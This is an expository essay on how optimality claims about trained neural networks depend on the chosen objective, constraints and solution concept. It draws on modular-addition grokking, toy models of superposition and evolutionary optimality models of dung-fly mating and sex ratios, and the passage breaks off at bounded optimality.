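# Choosing the objective and the constraints in loss-optimality models of neural networks

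## What an optimality claim about a network has to specify

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Researchers often find orderly structure in trained networks that no designer put there. A *loss-optimality model* explains this structure as the solution to an optimization problem. The modeller writes down what training minimizes, works out on paper which network does best, and compares that network with the trained one. Such models fit some small networks very closely, but how well they fit depends a great deal on what the modeller assumes training minimizes and what the modeller holds fixed.

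### Weights, loss and training

An input, written as a list of numbers, passes through layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. When the task is to pick one answer from a list, the network gives every answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is then cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer, averaged over the examples. When the output is a quantity, the usual loss is the mean squared error.

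*Gradient descent* starts from random weights, computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each one, moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. It does not compare the current network with distant alternatives. *Weight decay* also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

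A *feature* is, loosely, a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve in an image. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing firmly to any. The small systems below mostly avoid this problem because we can say exactly what their features are.

### Objective, feasible set, solution concept

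A loss-optimality model has three parts. The *objective* is the quantity to be minimized or maximized. The *feasible set* contains all the candidate solutions, and a *constraint* is any fact held fixed that makes this set smaller, such as the number of neurons or the form of the activation function. The *solution concept* is the criterion for what counts as a solution. It may be a global minimum, meaning that no other candidate does better. It may be a limit, meaning the solution that the minimizers approach as some quantity, such as the strength of the weight decay, goes to zero. Or it may be only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent therefore stops, even if a better solution exists elsewhere. Together the three parts determine the *derived optimum*, which one compares with the trained network.

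The sentence "the network learned the optimal solution" is neither true nor false until someone has stated all three parts. Even on a task as simple as addition, changing any one of them reverses whether the solution counts as optimal.

### Addition modulo a prime

To add two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ modulo $p$, add them as usual and subtract $p$ if the result is $p$ or more. With $p=113$, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on this task. They trained it for 40,000 passes over 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay strong enough to shrink every weight by about a tenth of a percent per step. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes,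 it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. It did not happen without weight decay or some other regularization.

What the network had learned was trigonometry. Its weights turned each input number into sine and cosine waves, where a wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the number runs from 0 to 112. Later layers combined the waves so that each candidate answer $c$ received a score close to a weighted sum of terms

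$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

every one of which peaks when $c$ is the correct sum. Of the 56 available frequencies the network relied on five. Removing any of the five from the output raised the loss markedly, and removing any of the others did no harm. Most single neurons were specialists too: for 433 of the 512, one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

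All of this describes what training produced. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, tried to derive it. They replaced the transformer with a network simple enough for proofs, in which neuron $i$ adds

$$(u_i(a)+v_i(b))^2\,w_i(c)$$

to the score of answer $c$, and the vectors $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights. They proved that, given at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every network with the largest possible margin (the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one, at the worst example and for weights of fixed size) has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency somewhere. They then trained such a network with 500 neurons at $p=71$, with a small penalty on a particular measure of weight size, and its neurons came out almost perfectly single-frequency.

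Morwani and colleagues themselves describe a second candidate for the optimal network, alongside the sine-wave network. It assigns two neurons to each pair $(a,b)$. One computes the square of a sum and the other subtracts the square of a difference, with weights chosen so that the two contributions cancel on every input except that pair, where they add 1 to the score of the right answer. The result is a lookup table that answers every question correctly and whose weights are spread evenly over all frequencies.

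Whether one network is better than the other depends on the objective. The two tie on accuracy. They also very nearly tie on cross-entropy alone, because multiplying all the weights of either network by a large number drives the probability of each correct answer towards 1 and the loss towards zero. The loss never reaches zero, so this objective has no global minimum. The sine-wave network does better only when the objective takes the size of the weights into account, as the margin does; Morwani and colleagues note that the lookup table has the lower margin.

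The feasible set matters just as much. The lookup table needs $2p^2$ neurons, which is 10,082 at $p=71$, and the trained network had 500. The network was too small to implement the lookup table, so the table's absence is no evidence about the objective. A narrower network without sparse frequencies might have fitted, but the construction does not settle that. The transformer used five frequencies, whereas the theorem has all of them. This discrepancy does not refute the theorem, because the transformer had a different architecture, saw less than a third of the data and trained under a different penalty. For the same reasons, the theorem does not automatically explain the transformer.

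*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows why an optimality claim has to specify the solution concept. Memana studied a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the whole addition table without weight decay. For a set of starting weights that random initialization has a positive probability of choosing, the neuron becomes inactive on every input after a finite time and the weights freeze. In the symmetric case, which Memana worked out explicitly, every frequency has the same share, $2/(p-1)$, in the frozen weights. This state is stationary but not a global minimum, even among one-neuron networks, because an inactive neuron leaves all answers equally probable, for a loss of $\log p$, while a neuron that stays active on one input pair can bring the loss down towards $\frac{p^2-1}{p^2}\log p$. The example refutes the claim that gradient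 descent on this task must end in a single frequency, but not the claim that the maximum-margin network has single-frequency neurons, because the theorem behind that claim requires a width far greater than one neuron.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that sine waves can represent modular addition, but that this doesn't mean training has to discover them. Several groups have therefore derived the waves from the course of training instead of from a final optimum. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that the waves emerge one after another in a two-layer network with squared activations. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons at $p=23$ and found single-frequency neurons that together covered all 11 frequencies. In their analysis, which assumes squared activations and small starting weights, frequencies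 compete within each neuron, and the one that wins starts out large with its input and output waves well aligned. An optimum over final weights can't determine which neuron takes which frequency, because swapping two neurons leaves the loss unchanged.

### Many features in few dimensions

The second system is the toy model of superposition. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can keep track of more features than it has dimensions, a dimension being one of the numbers in its internal state. In their model the input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which simply is a feature. Each is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix transposed expands it again:

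$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $b$ (the *biases*) to minimize the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance that the experimenter chooses.

With five features and two dimensions, what the trained model stores depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are active most of the time, the model gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and drops the other three. When they are rarely active, it stores more than two features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The overlap makes one feature look faintly like another, and the ReLU filters out part of this interference.

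Elhage and colleagues derived the losses of three candidates for the smallest case, two features in one dimension: keep only the first feature, $W=[1,0]$; keep only the second, $W=[0,1]$; or store both in opposite directions, $W=[1,-1]$, which is superposition. Suppose the features are equally important, the biases are zero, and each feature is active with probability $q=1-S$. Keeping one feature loses the other whenever it is active, so the expected loss is $q/3$. Superposition makes no error when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected loss of $q^2/3$. Superposition therefore has the lower expected loss at every $q$ below 1.

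If the biases are free to vary, the one-feature solution can output the average value of the feature it ignores, which lowers its loss to $q/3-q^2/4$. For features that are always active, that loss is $1/12$, or about 0.08, compared with about 0.14 for the opposite-directions solution with its own best biases. Changing only the feasible set therefore reverses the ranking of the two solutions for dense features.

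A comparison of hand-picked candidates may leave out the best solution. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates and set aside a fifth, in which all three features share the two dimensions. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe this arrangement, an equilateral triangle, as optimal when the three features are equally important and equally sparse. The best of the four candidates was therefore not necessarily the best overall, and in the symmetric case it was not. They also selected among the trained models used for comparison. In the two-feature experiment, they trained ten models at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the results of the rest. For some later experiments in two dimensions, they fitted each model several times and kept the best. This selection is reasonable for a claim about global minima, but would be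 wrong for a claim about what a typical run ends up with.

Other researchers have since derived more of the model's behaviour by restricting it in other ways. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave all features equal importance and studied models with very many features. Their main experiments used 10,000, with about 50 active at a time. Their derivation allows only arrangements in which $r$ features have direction vectors of equal length and the rest have none. It treats the interference as random noise and picks the $r$ with the lowest loss. It predicts that a narrow model should represent only some of the features, even though all are alike, and that a model above a critical width should represent all of them. Trained models followed the prediction closely, but in wide models the predicted loss was slightly higher than the measured one. A trained network cannot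 have a lower loss than the true minimum of a feasible set that it belongs to, so the derived optimum here is an approximation. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite number of features.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives a detailed geometry of the feature directions from the assumption that the network uses all the capacity of its weight matrix. Inspection of trained networks supported that assumption. This is a legitimate way to choose a constraint, but the constraint then does not count as a prediction about those networks.

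### Four objectives, and what to do when a prediction fails

Four objectives are in serious use for a given network and task. The *unregularized loss* is the training loss alone. A model that uses it predicts a solution that fits the training data as well as the architecture permits. The *loss with weight decay* predicts the best compromise between a good fit and small weights. The *maximum-margin limit* predicts the weight direction with the largest margin relative to the size of the weights. Under certain conditions, training approaches this direction as the weight penalty goes to zero or as training continues indefinitely. The *finite-time target* is the solution that a stated training procedure should reach within a stated number of steps.

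The choice of training loss within these objectives can change how the trained network computes. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies a related toy model trained to compute more ReLU functions than it has hidden neurons. Earlier work had found that the model did not compute in superposition when trained on squared error. The paper argues that it likely does when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily.

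A modeller whose derived optimum does not match the trained network can add weight decay to the objective, declare a rival solution infeasible, or require only a stationary point instead of a global minimum. Any of these changes may be the right correction. The frozen neuron is a stationary point, for example, and the biases do belong in the superposition model. But a modeller who can change any part of the claim after seeing the result can make almost any network count as optimal. Evolutionary biologists have argued over the same practice in explanations of animal traits. In both fields, the difficulty is distinguishing a correction that has independent support, or that yields a new prediction that could fail, from an *ad hoc adjustment*, which does neither.

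## How evolutionary biologists specify an optimality model

Biologists have been writing down the assumptions behind optimality claims for decades, partly in reply to critics who thought the claims empty. In his 1978 review *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith gave the standard list of what an optimality model of an organism needs: a set of possible phenotypes, a set of state equations, an optimization criterion and an assumption about heredity.

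A *phenotype* is an observable trait, such as a body size, a running gait or the proportion of sons in a brood. The *phenotype set*, the biologist's feasible set, contains the traits that could have evolved. The *state equations* describe how the organism's actions change its situation. For a running animal, they would be the laws of mechanics. The *optimization criterion* ranks the consequences. The assumption about heredity specifies how the trait passes from parents to offspring, which determines whether a successful trait can spread. Modellers often make the simplest assumption, that offspring copy their parents exactly.

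### The criterion is part of the hypothesis

The behavioural ecologist Geoffrey Parker's model of mating in dung flies has all of these parts. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, describes how Parker built it. When a female mates with two males, the second fertilizes about 80% of her eggs, so a male guards the female for a while after mating before he leaves to find another. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and also delays the search for the next female. Searching and guarding together took 156 minutes on average. If $E(c)$ is the average number of eggs a male fertilizes by copulating for $c$ minutes, the model has him maximize eggs per minute over the whole cycle,

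$$\frac{E(c)}{156+c}.$$

The best copulation time $c$ is the point at which the gain from one more minute equals the average gain per minute over the whole cycle, $E'(c)=E(c)/(156+c)$. With the curve that Parker measured, the best time is 41 minutes, while the flies averaged 36.

The phenotype set here is the range of possible copulation times, and the measured curve and the 156 minutes serve as the state equations. The model also needs a heredity assumption, for which Rice lists an infinite population, random mating, and asexual reproduction in which offspring have exactly their parents' copulation strategy. None of these is true of dung flies, but the model includes them to guarantee that the best available strategy takes over.

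The dung fly model assumes that selection maximizes eggs fertilized per minute, which nobody has observed. The ideal criterion is fitness itself, but as Rice notes, modellers usually substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, such as average energy intake in models of foraging. Maynard Smith argued that the choice of proxy is part of the hypothesis under test. The five-minute discrepancy may therefore mean that eggs per minute is the wrong criterion, for example because copulating flies are easier to catch. It may also mean that the curve is slightly off, or that the 156 minutes differ between males. It doesn't show that dung flies copulate for five minutes less than they should. Maynard Smith held that testing an optimality model tests specific hypotheses like these about constraints, criterion and heredity, not the general proposition that selection optimizes. The geneticist Richard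 Lewontin objected that this lets a modeller defend optimality against any failed prediction.

A good match between prediction and observation does not show that the criterion is correct either. Rice argues that a model can predict accurately even if nothing in it corresponds to what happened, so its parts need independent support. Parker provided such support in related work on how long male dung flies wait at a cowpat, where the species mates, before moving to a fresh one. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, uses this work as an example of testing a fitness function directly. The waiting times followed an exponential distribution. Parker measured how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long a male needed to find a new one. The measurements confirmed that, with this distribution of waiting times, all males had the same reproductive opportunity,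 so none would have gained by leaving earlier or later. This was an independent test because the measurements could have come out differently whatever the distribution of waiting times.

### Three derivations of the sex ratio

Most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers. Attempts to explain this sex ratio are a good example of how much the answer depends on the other parts of the model, because three biologists changed those parts one at a time. The philosopher Elliott Sober recounts that Darwin offered an explanation in 1871 and withdrew it in 1874, Carl Düsing published a mathematical model in 1884, and Ronald Fisher added the idea of parental expenditure in 1930.

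Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary sex ratios*, outlined Fisher's argument. Suppose male births are less common than female births. A newborn male then has better mating prospects than a newborn female and can expect more offspring. Parents who tend to produce sons therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same argument works with the sexes reversed.

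To turn this into a model, take a large population that mates at random, in which the average mother raises $m^*$ sons and $f^*$ daughters. Every child has one father and one mother, so the sons of a generation, taken together, contribute as much to the next generation as the daughters do. A mother with $m$ sons and $f$ daughters then has a genetic share in her grandchildren's generation proportional to

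$$W=\frac{m}{m^*}+\frac{f}{f^*}.$$

The average mother scores 2. The population is stable when no brood in the phenotype set scores more.

Fisher's phenotype set contains every brood that a mother can raise with a fixed amount of resources, where the amount needed per son is constant, as is the amount per daughter. In a stable population, half of the resources go to sons and half to daughters. If a son and a daughter need the same amount, the population raises equal numbers of each. If a son needs one unit, a daughter needs two and each mother has 12, the average brood is six sons and three daughters. In that population, every brood that uses all 12 units scores exactly 2, including one of twelve sons, so the model determines the average brood but not what any single mother does.

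The ecologist Robert MacArthur changed only the trade-off between sons and daughters in Fisher's model. Suppose that each additional son reduces the number of daughters a mother can raise by more than the last one did, so that the largest possible broods lie on a curve instead of a straight line. MacArthur's rule is that the stable brood has the largest product, $m\times f$. At the stable brood, a small move along the curve must leave $W$ unchanged, so $\delta m/m^*+\delta f/f^*=0$, which is also the condition for the product to be at its peak. For example, suppose a mother with $m$ sons can raise $12-m^2/9$ daughters. The product is largest at six sons and eight daughters. In a population with equal numbers of each sex (about 6.8 of both), a mother who switched to six and eight would score 2.05, compared with 2 for her neighbours. On a straight line, the rule gives Fisher's equal investment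 again. If the curve bends the other way, so that raising both sexes together is wasteful, no single mixed brood is stable, because mothers who specialize in one sex do better.

A mother's fitness is $W$, which depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The product $m\times f$ is a different quantity, which the modeller found and whose maximum happens to coincide with the stable state. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* treats the general problem of choosing such a quantity as fundamental. The *maximand*, the quantity that is maximized in a model, has to be chosen so that the model and the underlying population genetics arrive at the same equilibria.

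Hamilton returned to Fisher's assumption that a son and a daughter take equal resources to produce, but dropped random mating. *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) summarizes his model, in which the environment consists of isolated patches. Several mated females colonize each patch and lay their eggs there, and the offspring mate within the patch before they disperse. A mother's sons therefore compete with one another for the same few females.

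Let $n$ mothers found a patch and have broods of equal size. One of them makes a fraction $x$ of her brood male and the others a fraction $s$. Her genetic share through daughters is proportional to $1-x$. Her share through sons is the fraction of local matings they obtain, multiplied by the number of females on the patch:

$$W(x)=(1-x)+\frac{x}{x+(n-1)s}\,\Big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-s)\Big].$$

An extra son takes matings away from his own brothers, and he takes the place of a daughter with whom his brothers could have mated. Setting the derivative to zero at $x=s$, where no mother gains by deviating slightly from the rest, gives Hamilton's formula for the stable proportion of sons:

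$$s=\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

The predicted proportion of sons is 1/4 with two founding mothers and 9/20 with ten. As the number of mothers grows, the proportion approaches one half, the value Fisher predicted.

With one founding mother, the formula gives zero sons. For $n=1$ the expression above reduces to $W=2(1-x)$ as long as there are some sons, so fewer sons are always better. At exactly zero sons, the daughters go unmated and the expression no longer applies. Zero is therefore a limit that no successful brood attains, just as no finite weights bring cross-entropy to zero. If offspring come in whole numbers and one male can fertilize all his sisters, the best brood has one son. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, point out that most such models predict an all-female brood for an isolated mother, but that in many of the species concerned isolated mothers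 almost always produce both sexes. This refutes the prediction of exactly zero sons, but would not by itself refute a model that required at least one son. Testing that model would require counting the sons.

The formula also depends on heredity. Hamilton's theory has had many of its applications in parasitic wasps, which are *haplodiploid*: fertilized eggs become daughters with two sets of chromosomes, and unfertilized eggs become sons with one. Taylor and Bulmer derived the equilibrium for both systems of inheritance. For haplodiploids the stable proportion of sons is

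$$\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{n(4n-1)},$$

or about 21% for two mothers and 44% for ten. The mothers have the same broods to choose from and the same competition among brothers as before. The proportion is lower because inbreeding makes a haplodiploid mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons.

A case from social insects shows a larger effect. In a colony of ants, bees or wasps with one queen who mated once, sterile workers and random mating, the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. A worker is related to her sisters by 0.75 and to her brothers by 0.25. Bourke (2015) explains how Robert Trivers and Hope Hare used these numbers to derive the stable ratio of investment in females to males, which is 1:1 if the queen controls it and 3:1 if the workers do. To predict what such a colony does, a modeller has to decide whose interests the criterion describes, and the general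 theory of selection doesn't settle that.

All of these solutions are stable, but none is necessarily best for the population. Plus' *Mathematics sex evolution and parasitic wasps* explains this for the equal sex ratio. A population's maximum growth depends on its number of females, so everyone could probably do better if all parents had somewhat more daughters. That arrangement would not last, because a parent who had more sons than the others would then have more grandchildren. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. It is a solution concept, like the global minimum or the stationary point, and many biologists include models based on it among optimality models.

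### Which constraints the model keeps

In Hamilton's model, no mother can raise a larger brood than her neighbours. Without a constraint of this kind, the model would have no definite answer. But optimality models leave out many other things that might prevent a population from reaching the optimum. The biologist Orzack and the philosopher Sober described the difference between what is included and what is left out in terms of global and local constraints.

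A *global constraint* is a feature of the organism's biology, such as equal brood size, that the model treats as the same for all individuals. A *local constraint* is something that could keep the population from evolving the best available trait, such as random drift in gene frequencies or a gene that affects several traits. An optimality model includes the global constraints and omits the local ones. Orzack and Sober call it a "censored" model because natural selection is the only evolutionary force left in it.

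Their wasp example makes this concrete. Someone asking whether a wasp species has the optimal sex ratio can reasonably treat two facts as global constraints: males develop from unfertilized eggs, and the body has to be able to fly. Every wasp in the comparison shares these facts, so they have little or no bearing on whether the best sex ratio available to such a wasp can evolve. The absence of wasps the size of warblers is equally irrelevant to whether a wasp of normal size has the best size for its species. A trait that is best among the alternatives that the global constraints allow is *locally optimal*. (The terminology is unfortunate, since it is the global constraints that make the optimum local.)

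Genetics provides the clearest local constraint. Suppose that a gene has two variants and that individuals with one copy of each have the fittest trait. When two such individuals mate, on average only half of their offspring inherit one copy of each, so the fittest trait can never spread to the whole population, however strong selection is. A censored model leaves out this mechanism and wrongly predicts that everyone will have the trait. On Orzack and Sober's view, the model should get this wrong, because selection mattered a great deal and still did not produce the optimum. If the modeller had built the genetic obstacle into the phenotype set, the model might have predicted the population correctly, but calling the result optimal would then have meant little more than that it occurred.

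Orzack and Sober think the line between the two kinds of constraint is almost always clear in practice, because a modeller compares individuals within one population and can see what they share. Potochnik draws the line elsewhere. If a model claims to include every important influence on a trait, she requires all its significant constraints to be universal, meaning broad limits of physical and biological possibility. She treats constraints peculiar to the population, or possibly to its species or higher taxon, as separate evolutionary factors. Orzack and Sober count the development of males from unfertilized eggs as a global constraint, because every wasp in the comparison shares it. But it is also peculiar to certain groups of animals, so if it significantly limited the available sex ratios, it might count as a rival to selection under Potochnik's criterion. The same model, with the same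 prediction, could then demonstrate optimality under one criterion but not the other.

### Showing what selection contributed

Many biologists would reply that they use optimization models to improve our understanding of adaptations, not to prove that selection produces optimal solutions. Parker and Maynard Smith took this position in 1990, arguing that the models test how well we understand the constraints that influence the outcome of evolution. A failed prediction is then useful because it shows that the modeller has misunderstood something about the animal. Orzack and Sober accept this use but insist that the claim that a trait is optimal needs its own support, and they proposed a test for it.

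Potochnik explains the disagreement by separating two uses of the same model. In the *strong use*, the biologist claims that the model includes every important influence on the trait. This requires selection to be the only important influence and the predicted optimum to match the observed trait. In the *weak use*, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents what selection contributed. The model can then succeed even if drift, genetics or a recent change in the environment has moved the trait away from the predicted value. Potochnik argues that biologists seldom intend the strong use, because they put their effort into testing the fitness function, the range of possible traits and whether the trait is heritable, and comparatively little into testing whether the trait is exactly at the optimum.

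Potochnik's main example is another sex-ratio model. Females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* sometimes lay eggs in a host that already contains another female's brood. John Werren's optimality model predicts that the proportion of males in the second brood should rise with the size of the first, because a large first brood gives the second female's sons many unrelated mates. Orzack found in 1986 that the model fitted the data poorly and that the sex ratios varied a good deal. He suggested that the second female detects a chemical signal left by the first and responds to it imprecisely, and that a small first brood leaves too weak a signal. This explanation still needed evidence of its own. Orzack nevertheless thought that Hamilton's theory, on which Werren's model rests, gave insight into which way selection could push the sex ratio. Potochnik adds that the mismatch drew attention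 to what the model had left out.

The weak use could become too easy to defend, since almost any discrepancy can be attributed to some factor other than selection. Potochnik limits it by requiring that the trait be under selection, that the fitness function and the range of traits be accurate, and that selection have had time to act. If all these conditions hold, the model should show at least some qualitative agreement with the data. She also counts a model as in some sense a failure if it neglects a constraint that radically changes the outcome. Kangaroos, for instance, might do better if they ran on two legs, but the first changes in that direction would make them much worse at getting around. A model that predicts running kangaroos might be right about the advantage of running but would still be of little interest.

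Rice argues that many optimality models don't describe a causal process at all, whereas Potochnik, like Orzack and Sober, treats them as partial descriptions of the causes of a trait. Parker's model, for example, includes the dung fly's trade-offs and the point at which they balance, but not the steps by which the population got there. On Rice's view, the model explains an equilibrium, and the explanation depends on assumptions that guarantee the population will reach it.

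### From organisms to networks

Each part of Maynard Smith's anatomy has a counterpart in a loss-optimality model:

| Part of the model | In the sex-ratio models | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype set | The broods that a mother could raise | The weights that training could reach |
| State equations | How sons and daughters lead to grandchildren | How the weights produce outputs, and the outputs a loss |
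| Optimization criterion | A mother's genetic share in later generations | The objective |
| Heredity | How the tendency to have sons or daughters is passed on | The update rule, which computes the next weights from the current ones |

The phenotype set carries over most directly to neural networks. Just as a mother cannot use more resources than she has, a network cannot contain a lookup table that needs more neurons than it has. But a better set of weights that fits in the network may still not be reachable, because, as with the kangaroos, there may be no downhill path to it from the starting point.

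The state equations are known much more accurately for networks than for animals. Parker had to estimate from experiments how fertilization depends on copulation time, but a researcher can compute a network's loss exactly, apart from rounding, for any weights and any training example.

Although a network has no offspring, its update rule corresponds to heredity because both determine how the state at one moment leads to the state at the next, and so whether the system reaches the optimum. Both can also change the result when everything else stays fixed. Haplodiploid inheritance changes the stable proportion of sons for two mothers from 25% to 21%, and a different update rule can lead training to a different solution among several with the same loss.

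The analogy is weaker on competition. Selection acts on a population of variants, and a mother's best brood depends on what other mothers do. Ordinary training, unlike self-play or adversarial training, adjusts a single network whose loss doesn't depend on any other network. An evolutionarily stable strategy therefore has no direct counterpart in most of the cases considered here.

The analogy with neural networks fails most clearly for the criterion being optimized. Biologists conjecture a proxy for fitness, such as Parker's eggs per minute, and can explain a failed prediction by supposing that the proxy was wrong. A network's designer specifies the training loss, and anyone with the code can read it. If a trained network doesn't match the derived optimum, the modeller therefore can't explain the mismatch by supposing that the training loss was some other function.

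The training code does not settle the objective of a loss-optimality model. The strength of any weight decay is in the code, but the margin need not be, even though training on cross-entropy ends up maximizing it under certain conditions. Similarly, selection on individual mothers can lead to the largest product of the numbers of sons and daughters, although no mother's fitness is that product. The designer knows the rule for every step of training, but which quantity best describes where the steps lead is still a conjecture.

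## Deciding what counts as a constraint on a network

Someone who studies a trained network usually has a complete list of what limited it, whereas biologists have to discover what limits an animal. The training code and logs record the architecture, the data, the starting weights and every optimizer setting. The difficulty is deciding which of these facts the optimality model should hold fixed. If it fixes too few, the derived optimum may be a network that training could never have produced. Fixing all of them leaves only one possible network, which is trivially optimal.

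A modeller can use a fact about training in three ways. They can treat it as a constraint, which removes candidates from the feasible set. They can include it in the objective, which keeps the candidates but changes how they rank. Or they can leave it out of the loss-optimality model and use it only to explain why the trained network departs from the derived optimum, as biologists do with local constraints such as genetic drift.

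Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, divide the making of a neural network model into an architecture, an objective function and a learning rule. Roughly, the architecture determines which networks are possible, the objective function ranks them, and the learning rule determines which one training finds. This division is enough for the easy cases, but several facts could be assigned to more than one part.

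### Facts about the network and its data

The number of neurons and the connections between them are the most natural constraints, since adjusting the weights can't change them. But they are variables if somebody searched over architectures. Cao and Yamins compare that search to evolution, and the adjustment of weights to learning within a lifetime. A model of the architecture search has to let the width vary, and would normally include a penalty for extra neurons in the objective. Width makes a network depart from the predicted optimum only when the modeller derived that optimum for a different width, often an infinite one because the mathematics is easier.

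The activation function is a constraint for the same reason, but modellers often replace it with a more convenient one. He and colleagues, for example, analysed squared activations instead of ReLUs. Such an analysis describes a different set of networks from the one searched during training, so a match between the analysis and the trained network needs a further check, such as training a network with squared activations as well.

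*Tied weights* are weights that the code forces to be equal, as in the toy model of superposition, which uses one matrix and its transpose. If the code instead allowed two separate matrices and training made them nearly transposes of each other, a model that treated this similarity as a constraint would assume part of what it should explain. The usual mistake with biases is to fix values that training adjusts, as when a derivation for the superposition model sets them to zero.

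The training data belong to the objective, because the loss is an average over them. The modeller still has to choose whether to average over the actual examples or over the distribution they came from. For example, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained saw only 30% of the addition problems. A network can have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still get all the other problems wrong. A loss-optimality model that minimizes the average loss over all the problems therefore includes losses that training never measured, and the limited sample becomes a cause of the trained network's departure from the model's optimum.

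### Facts about the training run

The remaining facts concern how training moves through the feasible set. A network with two weights shows why these facts are hard to classify. Its output is $w_1+w_2$, and the correct output for its only training example is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero loss. The output depends on both weights in the same way, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ stays constant. Training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and training from $(2,-2)$ ends at $(3,-1)$.

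A modeller can describe the starting weights of the second run, $(2,-2)$, in all three ways. As a constraint, they limit the network to pairs with $w_1-w_2=4$, of which $(3,-1)$ has the lowest loss. As part of the objective, they make the best zero-loss solution the one nearest to $(2,-2)$, which is also $(3,-1)$. As a cause of departure, they explain why the network did not reach $(1,1)$, the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights. All three descriptions are correct here, but in a large network the effect of the starting weights may not reduce to something as simple as a distance.

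In real networks, the distribution that the starting weights are drawn from, including its scale, is usually the same in every run and can go into the model. The particular weights drawn differ between runs, so the draw is normally a cause of departure. Memana's single neuron freezes for some draws, and a model that leaves out the draw can predict at most how often that happens.

The optimizer also affects where training ends. One that moved $w_1$ ten times as fast as $w_2$ would go from $(0,0)$ to about $(1.82, 0.18)$. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, does not change where the gradient is zero, which is a reason not to count it as a constraint. But a large learning rate can act as one. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by about $1-\eta\lambda$,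 where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows, so training cannot normally settle there. Weight decay is also an optimizer setting, but it belongs in the objective when it amounts to a penalty.

We can treat the number of training steps as a limit on what training could reach or as a reason it fell short. Numerical precision limits which weights the computer can store, and rounding errors during training can also lead to worse weights.

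### The triviality argument

Each fact about the run that the modeller fixes makes the feasible set smaller. For the two-weight network, this set starts as the whole plane. Fixing the start at $(2,-2)$ and the method as gradient descent leaves the line on which $w_1-w_2=4$. This is still a real optimization problem, because exactly one point on the line has zero loss. If the modeller also fixes a learning rate at which each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and stops training after three steps, the only candidate left is $(2.488,-1.512)$, whose output is 0.976 instead of 2.

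That network is the only one in its feasible set, so it has both the lowest and the highest loss there. It would be optimal under any objective, including one unrelated to training. The same is true of a large network once the modeller has fixed the seed (the number that generates all the random choices), the order of the data, the optimizer and the number of steps. Every trained network is optimal in this sense. The model does predict the weights, but only because it amounts to running the training again, and its objective adds nothing to the prediction.

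The objective can add little to an explanation even when the constraints still allow many networks. Suppose a modeller wants to explain a feature of a trained network by showing that it is optimal. If networks picked from the feasible set without regard to their loss usually have that feature too, the constraints explain it, and optimality adds little.

### Fixing the machine and optimizing the program

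One possible stopping point is the equipment that the designer has to work with. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, took this approach to computer programs in general. The usual definition of a perfectly rational agent requires it always to choose the action with the highest expected value. Working out that action takes time, so outside trivial environments no real machine can meet the definition. Russell and Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality* instead, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

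$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

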